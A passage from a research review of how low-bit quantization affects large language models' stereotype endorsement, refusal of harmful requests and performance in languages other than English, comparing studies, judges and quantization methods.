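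The four low-bit builds also failed in different ways. At 2.79 bits, Qwen's main failure was not continuing the article, as a quarter of its answers repeated the opening and then stopped. When it did continue, it rebutted the stereotype almost as often as before. Among the answers that continued the article, rebuttals clearly declined only at 2.27 bits. So even within one model, the bit width at which rebuttals drop depends on whether an answer that only repeats the opening counts as a lost rebuttal.

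Gemma at 2.22 bits and Bonsai still produced text, but it contained stereotypes. One article's opening attacks parents who follow Cheondoism, a Korean religion. Full-precision Qwen repeated the opening and then objected that it overlooked the movement's humanist history. Bonsai continued the attack, adding that many of the children show signs of social anxiety. Across all articles, the share of Bonsai's answers that were endorsements rose from 7.7% to 28.1%.

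One model lost mostly outright refusals, and the other lost mostly corrections. At full precision, Qwen refused outright to continue in 26.1% of its answers and wrote a correction into another 59.5%. Bonsai refused in only 2.9% but still wrote corrections in 54.4%. In Gemma, outright refusals fell from 10.6% to 7.5%, while corrections fell from 52.8% to 28.3%.

Rebuttals can also fall while endorsements barely change. Ferrara's other test consists of 320 requests for advice, stories and posts, each of which takes a claim about a group for granted. On this test, Bonsai's rebuttals fell by 11.6 points, but its endorsements rose by only 1.8. Most of the lost rebuttals became compliance, meaning that the model fulfilled the request without asserting the stereotype itself. Gemma's rebuttals fell by 13.4 points at 2.22 bits, but more than half of its answers reached the length limit, so much of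 that drop may be due to cut-off text.

### How far the judges agree

The judges' results differ most for Gemma at 2.22 bits. On the article test, rebuttals fell by 27.6 points by Claude's count but only 9.8 by Gemini's. Part of the gap comes from Gemini's lower starting point, since it had found rebuttals in only 40.0% of the full-precision answers. Endorsements rose by 16.9 points according to Claude and by 5.0 according to Gemini. Gemma also hit the length limit in 22.9% of these answers, often while repeating itself. Among the answers it finished, endorsements rose by about 10 points by Claude's count. It seems reasonably safe to say that endorsements rose, but the increase could be anywhere from 5 to 17 points.

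For Bonsai, both judges at first found rises in endorsement, of 20.4 and 17.4 points. Ferrara then regenerated the answers with the same version of llama.cpp as the baseline. Claude's figure barely changed, at 19.5, but Gemini's fell to 9.5. A change in the judge may explain this. When Ferrara had 150 old answers rescored a day later, Gemini removed the endorsement label from 24 of the 75 answers that had it, and Claude removed none. The program that connected to Gemini had updated itself in the meantime and was adding about 520 tokens of its own before each request.

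A human annotator labelled 80 of the answers to check the two AI judges. Weighted to represent the full set, the sample contained 14.8% endorsements by the annotator's count, 14.1% by Claude's and 21.2% by Gemini's. Both judges counted too many rebuttals, 76% and 63% against the annotator's 47%, so a rebuttal rate such as 85.6% is probably too high. The changes in that rate are more reliable. Counting an answer as a rebuttal only when both judges labelled it as one still gives losses of 12.5 to 44.4 points at 2.8 bits and below, and changes of no more than 3 points at four bits and above. But the sample included no answers from Gemma or from any full-precision model, so it can't rule out that the judges' errors vary with precision.

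### Refusals of harmful requests

The same builds refused plainly harmful requests almost as often as the full-precision models did. Ferrara gave them 150 such requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with Gemini as the only judge. Full-precision Qwen refused 99.3% of the time, the 2.79-bit build 98.4% and Bonsai 98.8%. Gemma's refusal rate fell more, from 98.6% at full precision to 93.0% at 2.22 bits.

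Bonsai therefore refuses almost every harmful request but will usually continue a prejudiced article. Near-ties may be the reason, as with the flipped answers in the bias tests. The choice between refusing and complying is probably closer for a request to continue an article than for a blatantly harmful request, but Ferrara didn't measure this.

Smaller and older models did worse. Chen and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with AWQ and found that it answered 10.5% of harmful requests at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. They describe the step from 4 bits to 3 as the steepest, which matches their figures for AWQ and QLoRA but not for the other two existing methods they tested, where the step from 3 to 2 was larger. Even their repaired models went from answering 1.8% of requests at 4 bits to 12.4% at 2. As in the study's other tests, part of the rise had already appeared at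 8 bits, where rounding is unlikely to explain it. The comparison covers only attack success, not how coherent the 2-bit models still were.

Kadadekar's small models show a similar trend. The largest change in refusals, as counted by the judge, grew from 2.7 points at Q4_K_M to 8.2 at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K.

At 2 bits, choosing the wrong quantization method can reduce safety more than going from 4 bits to 2 with the right one. Kharinaev and colleagues tested QuIP# and AQLM, which stores groups of weights as sums of entries from learned codebooks. On their hard prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave 93.1% safe replies at full precision, 89.0% with 2-bit AQLM and 84.3% with 2-bit QuIP#. Its score with 4-bit QuIP# was almost the same, at 84.4%. Mistral 7B, however, fell from 79.5% with 4-bit QuIP# to 70.1% with 2-bit QuIP#, compared with 77.9% for 2-bit AQLM.

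### New stereotypes at three bits

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested smaller models at more closely spaced precisions. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. The models answered multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of bias. The study used only questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, 12,148 in all from five categories. For example, if a passage only mentions a grandfather and his grandson and the question asks which of them is forgetful, the right answer is "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each precision, for a total of 911,100 responses.

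They then took the questions on which a full-precision model had never chosen the stereotypical answer, and calculated the percentage that received at least one such answer after quantization. The table shows the results, with the rise in perplexity at 3 bits for comparison.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 83.3% |
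| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 27.5% |

Rath and Maliakkal generated answers with some randomness and did not repeat the full-precision run, so chance could produce such changes, but their averages make that unlikely. For Phi at 3 bits, 19.5% of all answers to the previously unbiased questions were stereotypical, and 21.1% of the questions had at least one stereotypical answer. The affected questions therefore got stereotypical answers in about nine of every ten tries. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two models.

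The count includes flips in only one direction. Hua and colleagues found that flips towards and away from bias often cancel out, and some did here too. On questions that the full-precision models had nearly always answered with the stereotype, the share of stereotypical answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Across all questions, that share rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, a much smaller increase than a figure like 21% of questions suggests.

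Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens a model's ability to withhold judgement, so that it falls back on stereotypes from its original training data. The figures support the loss of judgement, since "unknown" fell from 76.4% of answers to 63.1%. They don't support the fallback on stereotypes. The remaining answers name the other person in the passage, the one the stereotype doesn't target, and their share went from 6.1% to 12.7%. The lost "unknown" answers therefore split almost evenly between the two people, as they would if the models had started picking one at random. Rath and Maliakkal point out that Mistral chose the stereotype more than a third of the time at 3 bits, which is more than blind guessing among three options would produce. But a model that stopped choosing "unknown" and guessed between the two people would choose it up to half the time. (These averages pool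 three models, so one of them may still have leaned towards stereotypes.)

They also argue that perplexity doesn't reveal the damage. That is largely true for Mistral, but Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which would alarm anyone who checked. Perplexity is still a poor guide to which model has the larger problem, because it rose more for Qwen than for Mistral, while Mistral developed new stereotypes on three times the share of questions that Qwen did.

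### A slope or a cliff?

Rath and Maliakkal call their result a dose-response pattern, in which each reduction in precision adds some harm. If there were a threshold, safety would change little down to some bit width and collapse below it. Their percentages rise at almost every step, but most of the rise comes in the last one, from 4 bits to 3.

Whether the step from 4 bits to 3 needs a special explanation depends on the model. That step multiplies the variance of the rounding error by 4.6. The share of new stereotypes grew by a smaller factor in Qwen (2.7) and Mistral (3.2), and Qwen's had been growing at about the same rate per bit since 6 bits. A smooth increase can look like a sudden jump on a chart simply because rounding error grows exponentially as bits are removed. Phi does seem to break from its earlier trend, since its share grew by a factor of 2.6 from 8 bits to 6, 2.6 again from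 6 to 4, and then 6.2 from 4 to 3.

Rath and Maliakkal's statistical test can't show whether stereotypical answers increase gradually as bits are removed or jump suddenly at 3 bits. They fitted a regression in which the log-odds of a stereotypical answer change linearly with the number of bits, and found a significant slope, which a sudden jump would also have produced. The fitted slope implies that the odds rise by about 30% between 16 bits and 3, while the average shares of stereotypical answers imply about 50%, so the harm is more concentrated at the low end than the line suggests.

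Ferrara's results look more like a threshold. When Qwen3.6-27B reasoned before answering the requests for advice, stories and posts, it endorsed stereotypes in 17.0 to 17.6% of answers in every build from 8.5 bits down to 4.3, and in 22.2% at 2.79. One hint of earlier change comes from the article test at 4.31 bits, where outright refusals to continue fell by 7.5 points and corrections rose by as much, leaving the total of rebuttals unchanged.

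Rath and Maliakkal found damage at 3 bits and Ferrara found almost none, but much of this apparent disagreement comes from how the studies label bit widths. Rath and Maliakkal give nominal widths and used MLX, a framework from Apple, with groups of 64 weights. MLX stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group, which adds half a bit per weight, so their "3-bit" models probably use about 3.5 bits per weight. That width is within the range that Ferrara did not test, and Ferrara's own "3-bit" models are above that range.

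Precision alone doesn't explain the losses. Ferrara also used 150 BBQ questions of the same ambiguous kind. Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.9% at both full precision and 2.79 bits, then dropped to 75.9% at 2.27 bits. Gemma scored 100% at 2.22 bits. The larger models thus kept a behaviour at 2.8 bits that the smaller ones had begun to lose at about 3.5. They are also newer, and their builds give extra bits to selected layers, so the comparison can't show which difference protected them.

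When the large models respond to prejudiced articles, safety drops sharply somewhere between 4.0 and 2.8 bits. Their direct refusals don't follow this pattern well, since they barely dropped in Qwen, and neither do Llama-2's refusals, which weakened step by step from 8 bits down.

### Lost ability and lost safety

The clearest sudden drops are in general ability. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tested how well models recall facts. At 4 bits, the right answer usually slipped a little in the model's ranking of possible next words but typically stayed in the top five. At 2 bits, it fell to a rank in the thousands, accuracy dropped to zero, and the models produced common words such as "the". *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-focused models, with 7 to 11 billion weights, on 67 tasks that involve using software tools. Their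 scores at 8 bits ranged from 19% to 81%, but all three collapsed between the formats Q3_K_M and Q2_K.

A model quantized below four bits may fail to rebut a stereotype because it endorses it or because it can no longer write a coherent sentence. These are different problems, and human raters can tell them apart. Kharinaev and colleagues had their linguists mark gibberish and repeated text as errors rather than as safe or unsafe. With 2-bit QuIP#, safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 percentage points and errors by 5.6, so about half of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of coherence.

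The same model also became worse at recognising safe behaviour, with its score on the multiple-choice SafetyBench falling from 73.9% to 54.7%. The abliterated version of Llama, which was deliberately edited to remove refusals, had lost none of its score on that test. Heavy quantization, unlike abliteration, seems to damage the model's understanding as well as its tendency to refuse.

Another way to separate the two is to compare models of similar ability. PrismML reports average scores on 15 ability tests of 85.1 for Qwen3.6-27B at full precision, 85.0 for a build at 5.2 bits, 72.7 for one at 2.8 bits and 76.1 for Bonsai at 1.125 bits. If lost ability caused the endorsement of stereotypes, the 2.8-bit build should endorse them at least as often as Bonsai. In Ferrara's tests it endorsed them far less often. Even among the answers that continued the article, its endorsements rose by 3.5 points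 by Claude's count, and Bonsai's by 22.0. PrismML has an interest in making conventional 2-bit builds look weak, and it ran its tests with reasoning on, while Ferrara ran the article test with reasoning off. Still, the gap in endorsements is large, and the build with the lower ability score endorsed stereotypes less often.

A quick check of ability may not reveal much either. In PrismML's tests, the 2.8-bit build scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, against 93.4 at full precision. But on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 57.5 against 93.3. PrismML also reports that a Gemma-4-31B build at 3.0 measured bits averaged 73.3, against 84.6 at full precision. Gemma's general ability has therefore already dropped at 3.0 bits, which is inside the gap that Ferrara left open. Testing how that build responds to prejudiced articles would help to close the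 gap.

### Models trained at one bit

Rounding a finished model's weights to one or two bits damages it severely, but a model can learn to work with very coarse weights during training. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) describes models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and +1, which amounts to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per weight. These models matched the perplexity of full-precision LLaMA models of the same size from 3 billion weights upwards. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) presents a model of this type with 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens, that performs about as well as full-precision models of similar size in language understanding, mathematics, coding and conversation. These tests don't measure whether such models refuse harmful requests as reliably as full-precision ones.

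PrismML built Bonsai from Qwen3.6-27B, which was already trained. In the 1-bit version, each weight is either −1 or +1, and every group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale, so storage averages 1 + 16/128, or 1.125, bits per weight. The ternary version also allows zero and uses 1.71 bits per weight. The 15 tests in PrismML's announcement cover mathematics, coding, tool use, instruction following, knowledge and vision, but not safety.

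Ferrara found that only a small fraction of Bonsai's weights match what direct rounding would have produced, and that the parts left at full precision had changed too. Bonsai is therefore a retrained model, so Ferrara leaves it off the quantization curve. Its stereotyping may come from the retraining and have little to do with the number of bits. Its failures are at least compatible with that explanation. Bonsai still refused harmful requests and made most of its corrections, but it almost stopped refusing to write prejudiced articles, which could happen if the retraining data contained few such refusals.

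Retraining Qwen3.6-27B the same way at 16 bits would show how much of the change comes from the data. An easier test would be to run the ternary version through QuantiBias. It has the same maker and starting model as the 1-bit version, but finer weights and higher ability scores. If it endorsed stereotypes just as often, the retraining would become the most likely cause.

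## Does quantization damage other languages more than English?

Almost all the results so far come from tests in English, but people run quantized models in many other languages. Researchers have compared languages mostly on general abilities, such as answering knowledge questions, solving mathematics problems, translating and predicting ordinary text. These tests show how well a model still understands a language such as Korean or Arabic, which it must do to recognise a harmful request, but not whether it still refuses one.

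### The first broad comparison

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) tested four quantized multilingual models, with 8 to 103 billion weights, in up to 23 languages. It concluded that quantization harms performance most in languages not written in the Latin alphabet. With a coarse 4-bit method, the largest model, Command R+, lost 0.7% of its full-precision score in five European languages and 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With the more common 4-bit method, which gives each small group of weights its own scale, the losses shrank to 0.4% and 0.7%.

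Scores fell far more in mathematics. At 4 bits, the 35-billion-weight Command R lost 13.1% of its score on school mathematics problems in five other languages, compared with 2.2% in English. In Command R+, however, the usual 4-bit method lowered scores more in English (2.0%) than in the other languages (1.5%) across the tests that allowed a comparison.

The study's best-known result is that automatic tests miss much of the damage. For 4-bit Command R+, they showed a loss of 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, while human ratings showed losses of 16.0% and 16.6%. These percentages are on different scales. For each of 150 difficult prompts, raters chose the better of two answers, one from the quantized model and one from the original. Two equally good versions would each win 50% of the time, so a "16% drop" means the quantized version won 42%.

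With 150 prompts, the standard error of such a win rate is about 4 percentage points, or 8 on the study's scale. The losses in Japanese and French are therefore probably real, but the ratings are too noisy to rank the languages reliably. They also show no effect of script, since the drop averaged 10.6% in French and Spanish and 10.3% in Japanese and Korean. In English it was 7.4%.

### A wider gap at three bits

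The gap is much larger in small models at lower precision. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantized Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 3 bits with GPTQ, calibrated on English web text, and measured perplexity in nine languages. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of a text's N tokens. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

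The table shows how many times higher perplexity was after quantization, and how much of the increase Thomas's repair method removed.

| Language | Qwen, increase | Llama, increase | Qwen, share repaired | Llama, share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35× | 1.39× | not repaired | not repaired |
| Spanish | 1.60× | 1.66× | 36% | 52% |
| French | 1.64× | 1.71× | 38% | 54% |
| Russian | 2.12× | 2.39× | 57% | 72% |
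| Chinese | 2.39× | 2.89× | 71% | 76% |
| Hindi | 2.73× | 2.14× | 83% | 69% |
| Japanese | 3.04× | 2.79× | 70% | 73% |
| Korean | 3.49× | 3.00× | 75% | 77% |
| Arabic | 4.37× | 3.65× | 79% | 80% |

A 4.37-fold rise means that the probability Qwen gave to the correct next token in Arabic fell by 77% (as a geometric mean), compared with 26% in English. These losses are per token, and they multiply across the tokens in a word. Tokenizers often split words in languages such as Arabic and Hindi into more tokens than English words, so the gap per word is probably wider.

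Qwen's accuracy fell sharply in English too. On GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English, from 52.1% to 30.7% in Japanese and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. Each drop was 21 to 23 points, but Japanese and Korean started closer to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they lost a larger share of their margin over guessing. English kept 42% of that margin, Japanese 21% and Korean 12%.

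Thomas's repair method adds a small correction to each layer of the quantized model. A layer with quantized weights W turns an input x into Wx, and the correction changes this to Wx + ½ABx. The matrix B reduces the input to two numbers, and A expands them to the size of the layer's output. This keeps A and B small, so together they add only 0.12% to the model's weights per language. Thomas trained a separate pair for each language on 256 text samples and left the quantized weights unchanged. Training took under 20 minutes on one GPU. When the model runs, the software selects the correction for the user's language.

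The method reduced Qwen's Arabic perplexity from 34.91 to 13.70, compared with 7.99 at full precision. Accuracy recovered much less. Across the eight other languages, the corrections regained 28% of the lost accuracy in Qwen, 17% in Llama, and only 8.5% in the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of the repair doesn't seem to depend on the language, although Thomas takes the recovery as evidence that the corrections undo errors specific to each language. A single correction of the same size, trained on a mixture of Arabic, Japanese, Korean and French, recovered 64.6% of the perplexity loss in those languages, almost as much as the 65.4% from separate corrections. The separate corrections did 3 to 9 points better in Arabic, Japanese and Korean but 16 points worse in French. Thomas also trained and tested the corrections on the same kind of web text, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that kind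 of text, which would help explain why accuracy recovered so little.

### Four bits without calibration data

English calibration data is an obvious possible cause of a gap like this. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, ruled it out by using NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration data. The study tested four small models on MMLU Pro X Lite, a knowledge test with ten options per question. The table shows the percentage points lost in each language, where a negative number is a gain.

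| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 5.4 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −0.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | −1.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 1.2 |

Swahili lost the most on average, 7.4 points compared with 3.6 for English. Many of the individual changes could be due to chance, because the standard error of a change is up to about 2.7 points. The pattern also differs between models, with Arabic losing 11.4 points in one Gemma model and 0.7 in the other.

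Some of the scores don't measure knowledge. Full-precision Qwen 3.5 4B scored only 3.6% in Hindi, although guessing would give 10%. This score was low before quantization, yet Soualhi treats such scores as a collapse caused by quantization. The same model answered 85% of questions correctly on a test of everyday physical reasoning written in Hindi, so it does understand the language. It probably failed to give its answers in the required form, as models in Soualhi's logs did when they produced tokens that weren't among the options. Qwen's tiny losses in Hindi are therefore meaningless. Some of the largest losses are also doubtful, because the quantized 2B model scored below 10% in Russian, Swahili and Yoruba, which again suggests answers in the wrong form.

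### Two studies that point the other way

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared several model compression methods, including three kinds of quantization, and concluded that compression disproportionately harms multilingual performance. For example, a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.9% of its score on standard knowledge tests but only 90.1% of its "multilingual and cultural" score.

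The study's own detailed results don't support this conclusion for quantization. Half of the multilingual and cultural score comes from BBQ, an English bias test. The other half comes from Global-MMLU-Lite, which covers many languages, but the GPTQ build kept only 90% of its score on that test in English too. The two scores differ mainly because they come from different tests.

Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in low-resource languages, those with little training text, when they compared languages on Global-MMLU-Lite alone. The table shows the share of the full-precision score that each build kept.

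| Build | Ten high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | 96% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 87% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit SmoothQuant | 91% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit AWQ | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 8-bit SmoothQuant | 96% | 97% |

The grouping is loose, since it counts Korean and Indonesian as low-resource, and the test has only about 400 questions per language. But the losses in individual languages don't follow the expected order either. In the GPTQ build of Llama, German and Italian each lost 10 points, while Chinese and Japanese lost about 4 and Bengali less than 1. After adjusting for guessing, this build still lost more in the high-resource languages, where it kept 77% of its margin over chance, than in the low-resource ones, where it kept 83%.

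In the other study, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) quantized Llama 3.3 70B to three GGUF sizes, which are about 4.6, 3.5 and 2.8 bits per weight based on file size. They made three builds at each size, using importance matrices computed from English, Norwegian and Malayalam text respectively. They tested every build on the same questions in English and Norwegian. None of the differences between calibration languages was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Calibrating on Norwegian text didn't improve the answers in Norwegian, and calibrating on Malayalam text didn't make them clearly worse.

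This is good evidence that the language of the calibration text matters little for a large model in this format, even below 3 bits. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim in the title, because the significance tests compare one calibration language with another and don't check whether Norwegian and English lost different amounts from full precision. Norwegian is also closely related to English and uses the same alphabet. Borgersen and Goodwin didn't test any answers in Malayalam, where a loss would have been more likely.

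### English calibration text

Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, tested the effect of calibration text most directly. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits several times with the same method and the same amount of calibration text, changing only its language. They also tested plain rounding, which uses no calibration text. The table shows the resulting rise in perplexity on Wikipedia articles, calculated from their figures. The last column is for calibration text divided equally among the ten languages.

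| Language | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English sample | GPTQ, ten-language sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| isiXhosa | 22% | 29% | 12% |
| Yoruba | 24% | 28% | 12% |
| Zulu | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| Sotho | 32% | 62% | 18% |
| Igbo | 33% | 66% | 27% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

When calibrated on English text, GPTQ did worse than plain rounding in all nine other languages, while English barely changed. When calibrated on the mixed text, it did better than plain rounding in every language, and six of the nine came within about a point of English or did better. English calibration text therefore causes a large part of the gap in GPTQ builds. It can't be the only cause, because the gap also appears with plain rounding, and Hausa and Igbo still lost more than twice as much as English with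 the mixed text.

GPTQ is sensitive to its calibration sample because it preserves each layer's output only on that text. Suppose Hausa text produces combinations of activations that almost never occur in English. If the sample is English, errors on those combinations barely affect the total error that GPTQ minimizes, so it does little to prevent them. When GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, it can even make the layer less accurate on Hausa while keeping it accurate on English.

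AWQ uses the sample only to find the channels with the largest activations, and Chimoto and colleagues found that the same channels stood out in every language. The average perplexity of their AWQ builds varied only from 14.5 to 15.0 across samples in different languages, compared with 18.1 to 24.9 for GPTQ. (Several AWQ builds score better than the full-precision model, in Zulu by about a quarter. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the tests of the AWQ builds may have differed in some other way. The AWQ builds are therefore best compared only with each other.)

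Calibrating on text in the user's language doesn't always work. GPTQ had a worse perplexity in Swahili when calibrated on Swahili text (9.63) than on English text (8.73). Chimoto and colleagues attribute this to an unusually narrow range of activations in the Swahili sample. Better perplexity also brought only small gains on tasks. On a multilingual knowledge test, GPTQ scored 48.9% with an English sample and 50.5% with the best multilingual one, each with a margin of error of about 1 point.

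The GGUF format seems to be less sensitive than GPTQ to the language of the calibration text. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, made GGUF builds of Llama-3.1-8B with importance matrices from English or Bengali text. At 4 bits, the choice of language changed translation quality by no more than 0.2 points on COMET, an automatic score for translations. Bengali text helped only at 2 bits. Borgersen and Goodwin found no such benefit at 2.8 bits, but their model was almost nine times larger and they didn't test Bengali or any other Indian language. So it makes sense that Thomas, who used GPTQ with English text on small models at 3 bits, found such a wide gap.

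### Script or scarce training text?

Marchisio and colleagues' comparison of scripts can't show whether the alphabet itself matters. Their Latin-alphabet languages are all European ones with a lot of text online. The four other languages differ from English in vocabulary and grammar as well as script, and three of them (Arabic, Chinese and Korean) have the least text in mC4, a large collection of web pages. Marchisio and colleagues used mC4 as a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers didn't publish. The amount of mC4 text in each language accounted for 63% of the variation in Command R+'s losses with the coarse 4-bit method, but that figure is based on only nine languages.

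Japanese and Italian use different scripts, but mC4 contains about the same amount of text in each (164 and 162 GB). In Command R+, Japanese lost 1.4% and Italian 1.2% with the coarse method, and both lost 0.4% with the usual one. This suggests that the loss depends on the amount of text rather than the script. In the smaller Command R, however, Japanese lost 2.3% and Italian only 0.1%.

Languages with little training text that use the Latin alphabet are a better test, and all seven African languages in Chimoto and colleagues' study are of this kind. With plain rounding, their perplexity rose by 20 to 42%, compared with 16% for Chinese. Swahili, which had the largest average loss in Soualhi's tests, also uses the Latin alphabet.

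Translation shows much the same pattern. Marie and Fujita tested five models with up to 70 billion weights in 55 languages. Llama-3.1-8B in the NF4 format lost 0.3 COMET points translating from French into English and 1.5 from Japanese, but 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, Polish lost 0.9 points and Zulu, which uses the Latin alphabet, lost 6.2. NF4 uses no calibration data, so calibrating on English text can't explain these losses. Marie and Fujita warn that a COMET point doesn't mean the same thing in every language, but this is unlikely to account for such large differences.

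Scarce training text therefore seems to matter more than script when quantization uses no calibration data. But in Thomas's study, Chinese and Japanese lost far more than French, even though all nine languages tested have plenty of training text. English calibration text is a likely reason. In Chimoto and colleagues' test, switching from plain rounding to GPTQ with English text added 6 points to the rise in perplexity for French and 12 for Chinese. If GPTQ protects performance on text that resembles its calibration sample, a language will lose more the less it has in common with English, in script and in other ways.

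### Tokenization and weaker starting ability

Even before quantization, models tend to perform worse in the languages with the least training data, and Marie and Fujita found that the lower a language's score at full precision, the more it fell after quantization. Near-ties could explain this, as they did for the flipped answers in the bias tests, because they are probably more common in languages where a model performs worse.

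The Russian results in Soualhi's tests fit this explanation. The smaller Qwen model fell from 23.6% to 7.5%, while the larger one started at 61.2% and ended at 62.8%. But the larger model also has twice as many weights, which protects it in other ways. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, Llama was weakest in Yoruba, Swahili and Bengali, yet the GPTQ build lost 2 points or less in each. Yoruba was only 10 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. Bengali was 20 points above guessing and lost less than one, so a weak start doesn't always lead to a large loss.

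The evidence on tokenization is weaker. Soualhi attributes the large loss in Russian to a tokenizer that cuts Cyrillic words into many pieces, which would let errors build up over a longer sequence. If the two Qwen models share a tokenizer, as models in one family usually do, the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model lost nothing in Russian.

Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026) suspected the same problem in Bangla (Bengali), but in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, 8-bit GPTQ versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 2.5 points on any of five Bangla tests, and usually less than one. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, lost up to 32 points at 8 bits. The label of its quantized version includes the name ShiningValiant3, which suggests that someone had also retrained the model, so the loss may have little to do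 with quantization. The study has no English tests for comparison.

None of these studies varied tokenization while keeping the language the same. Serbian would allow such a test because it uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Giving a quantized model the same questions in each alphabet would change the script and the number of tokens but not the words or grammar. If quantization hurt the model much more in Cyrillic, the cause would have to be the script, the tokenizer or the amount of training text in each alphabet.

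## Is the loss of safety also larger outside English?

A model that understands Korean less well after quantization may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognize the harm, or it may produce nothing usable.

The most direct evidence comes from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, which also found the small losses in English described earlier. They tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B at full precision and with five quantization methods. GPTQ and AWQ store the weights in 4 bits, while FP8, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant use 8 bits for both weights and activations. The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, of which the study used English, Korean and Arabic. Each model answered every request three times with different random seeds. A judge model, Gemini 2.5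 Flash Lite, labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or unrelated to the request).

### Six four-bit builds

The table gives the percentage of safe answers at full precision and the change in percentage points after 4-bit quantization.

| Model and build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, full precision | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
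| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full precision | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, full precision | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Average change, six builds | −0.9 | −5.7 | −6.5 |

Korean and Arabic both lost more than English in every build. The 8-bit builds show the same order on a much smaller scale, with average losses of 0.1 points in English, 1.1 in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic. (These averages leave out Gemma with SmoothQuant, which produced almost nothing but nonsense.)

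Judging by the spread across the three runs, the standard error of the change in Llama's GPTQ build is about 4 points in Korean and 2 in Arabic, so the Arabic loss is clear and the Korean loss less so. For Qwen's GPTQ build, the standard errors are about 0.6 points in Korean and 1.6 in Arabic, and both losses are much larger than their standard errors.

GPTQ lost more safe answers than AWQ in all three languages and all three models, and the difference was largest in Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues kept each method's original calibration settings, so they calibrated GPTQ on English web text. English calibration text also made GPTQ worse than plain rounding at predicting text in other languages, so it probably contributed to GPTQ's greater safety loss. Repeating the GPTQ builds with Korean and Arabic calibration samples would test this.

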